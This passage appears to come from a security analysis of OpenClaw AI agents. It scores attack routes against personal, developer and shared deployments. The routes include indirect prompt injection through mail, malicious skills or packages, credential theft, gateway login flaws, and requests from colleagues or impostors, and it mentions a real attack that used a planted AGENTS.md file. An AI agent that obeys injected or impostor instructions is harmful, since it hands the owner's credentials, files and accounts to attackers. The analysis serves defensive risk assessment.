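**Ordinary access-control flaws rank first.** The gateway and the message channels account for 240 of the 470 advisories, or 51%. A working exploit for such a flaw succeeds almost every time, and a more resistant model does not stop it. Some of the flaws were very basic. For example, OpenClaw used to recognise permitted Telegram users by username, which a stranger can claim once the user gives it up. The developers had an automated test to confirm that OpenClaw accepted usernames. Their fix reversed the test, which now confirms that OpenClaw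 rejects usernames and requires permanent account numbers.

Two of MITRE's four cases, the open control pages and the one-click attack, support this ordering. But developers can fix access-control flaws permanently, and they have fixed the ones in those advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues examined in detail. The ordering therefore fits OpenClaw as it was in February 2026, and installations not updated since, better than it fits an up-to-date installation.

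### A ranking from stated criteria

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the ways an attacker can get in with the results of getting in. The ranking below covers only the ways in. Arbitrary command execution can result from several of them, so it counts under "authority gained" instead of having its own entry. A higher score is worse for the owner.

| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
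| Effort for the attacker | Needs a new flaw, or a hold on the machine or an account | Has to find an exposed target or get the owner to install something | Only has to send or publish something the agent will take in during normal work |
| Evidence of real use | Tests and demonstrations | At least one real attack | Repeated criminal attacks |
| Authority gained | One minor tool or account | Copies of credentials and private files | Everything the agent can do |
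| Chance of detection | The owner would probably notice | Other people or the logs may reveal it | It looks like normal work or leaves few signs |
| Difficulty of recovery | Change a setting or a password | Rebuild the machine or replace the credentials | Do both, and deal with harm that can't be undone |

The next table applies these criteria to a personal OpenClaw agent that runs on its owner's laptop and reads the owner's mail. The agent has default settings and current software, and its owner sometimes installs skills. Scores with a question mark are judgements. The others are based on reported attacks, tests or documented settings.

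| Way in | Effort | Real use | Authority | Detection | Recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3? | 3? | 13 |
| Malicious skill, tool server or package | 2? | 3 | 3 | 2? | 3? | 13 |
| Malware that copies the agent's credentials | 1? | 3 | 2 | 3? | 3? | 12 |
| Flaw in the gateway or its login | 1? | 1 | 3 | 3? | 3? | 11 |
| Request from someone posing as the owner | 1? | 1 | 3 | 2? | 3? | 10 |

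Fourteen of the 25 scores are judgements, so a difference of one point means little. All the rows have the same recovery score, because every attack route can lead to both the laptop and the accounts. Recovery would matter more in a comparison with an agent that had its own machine and its own limited accounts.

The tie at the top helps explain why informed people disagree. If real use counts double, malicious components lead with 16 points and injection falls to third with 14. If the attacker's effort counts double, injection leads by 16 to 15. For a personal agent, injection should probably come first. The owner can stop installing skills and still have a useful assistant, but an assistant that can't read email from strangers is of little use for managing an inbox.

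The order changes for other deployments.

| Way in | Personal agent | Developer's machine | Shared agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Malicious skill, tool server or package | 13 | 14 | 12 |
| Malware that copies the agent's credentials | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Flaw in the gateway or its login | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| Request from a colleague, or from someone posing as a permitted user | 10 | 10 | 13 |

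On a developer's machine, malicious components rank first. Coding agents routinely install packages, so an attacker who publishes one may not have to persuade anybody, which raises the effort score to 3. Injection gains a point for real use because of the actual attack that used a planted AGENTS.md file, and loses one for detection because a developer is usually there to watch. The changes to the effort and detection scores are judgements.

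When an agent is shared, a request from a colleague moves from last place to joint first in the ranking of failure modes. This is because the colleague only has to ask, as tests by Shapira et al. showed, and the request looks like normal use.

The remaining changes for a shared agent are judgements. Malicious components and credential-stealing malware each lose a point for real use, since the known attacks mostly hit individuals rather than teams. Gateway flaws gain a point because a company is more likely to install OpenClaw from a container image. According to OpenClaw's documentation, these images accept connections from outside the machine by default, so their safety depends on the login.

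The totals don't account for how reliably an attempted attack works. This omission matters most for an installation that breaks the tables' assumptions. An owner whose control page is open to the internet without a login should close it first, and OpenClaw's built-in security audit can help find such settings.
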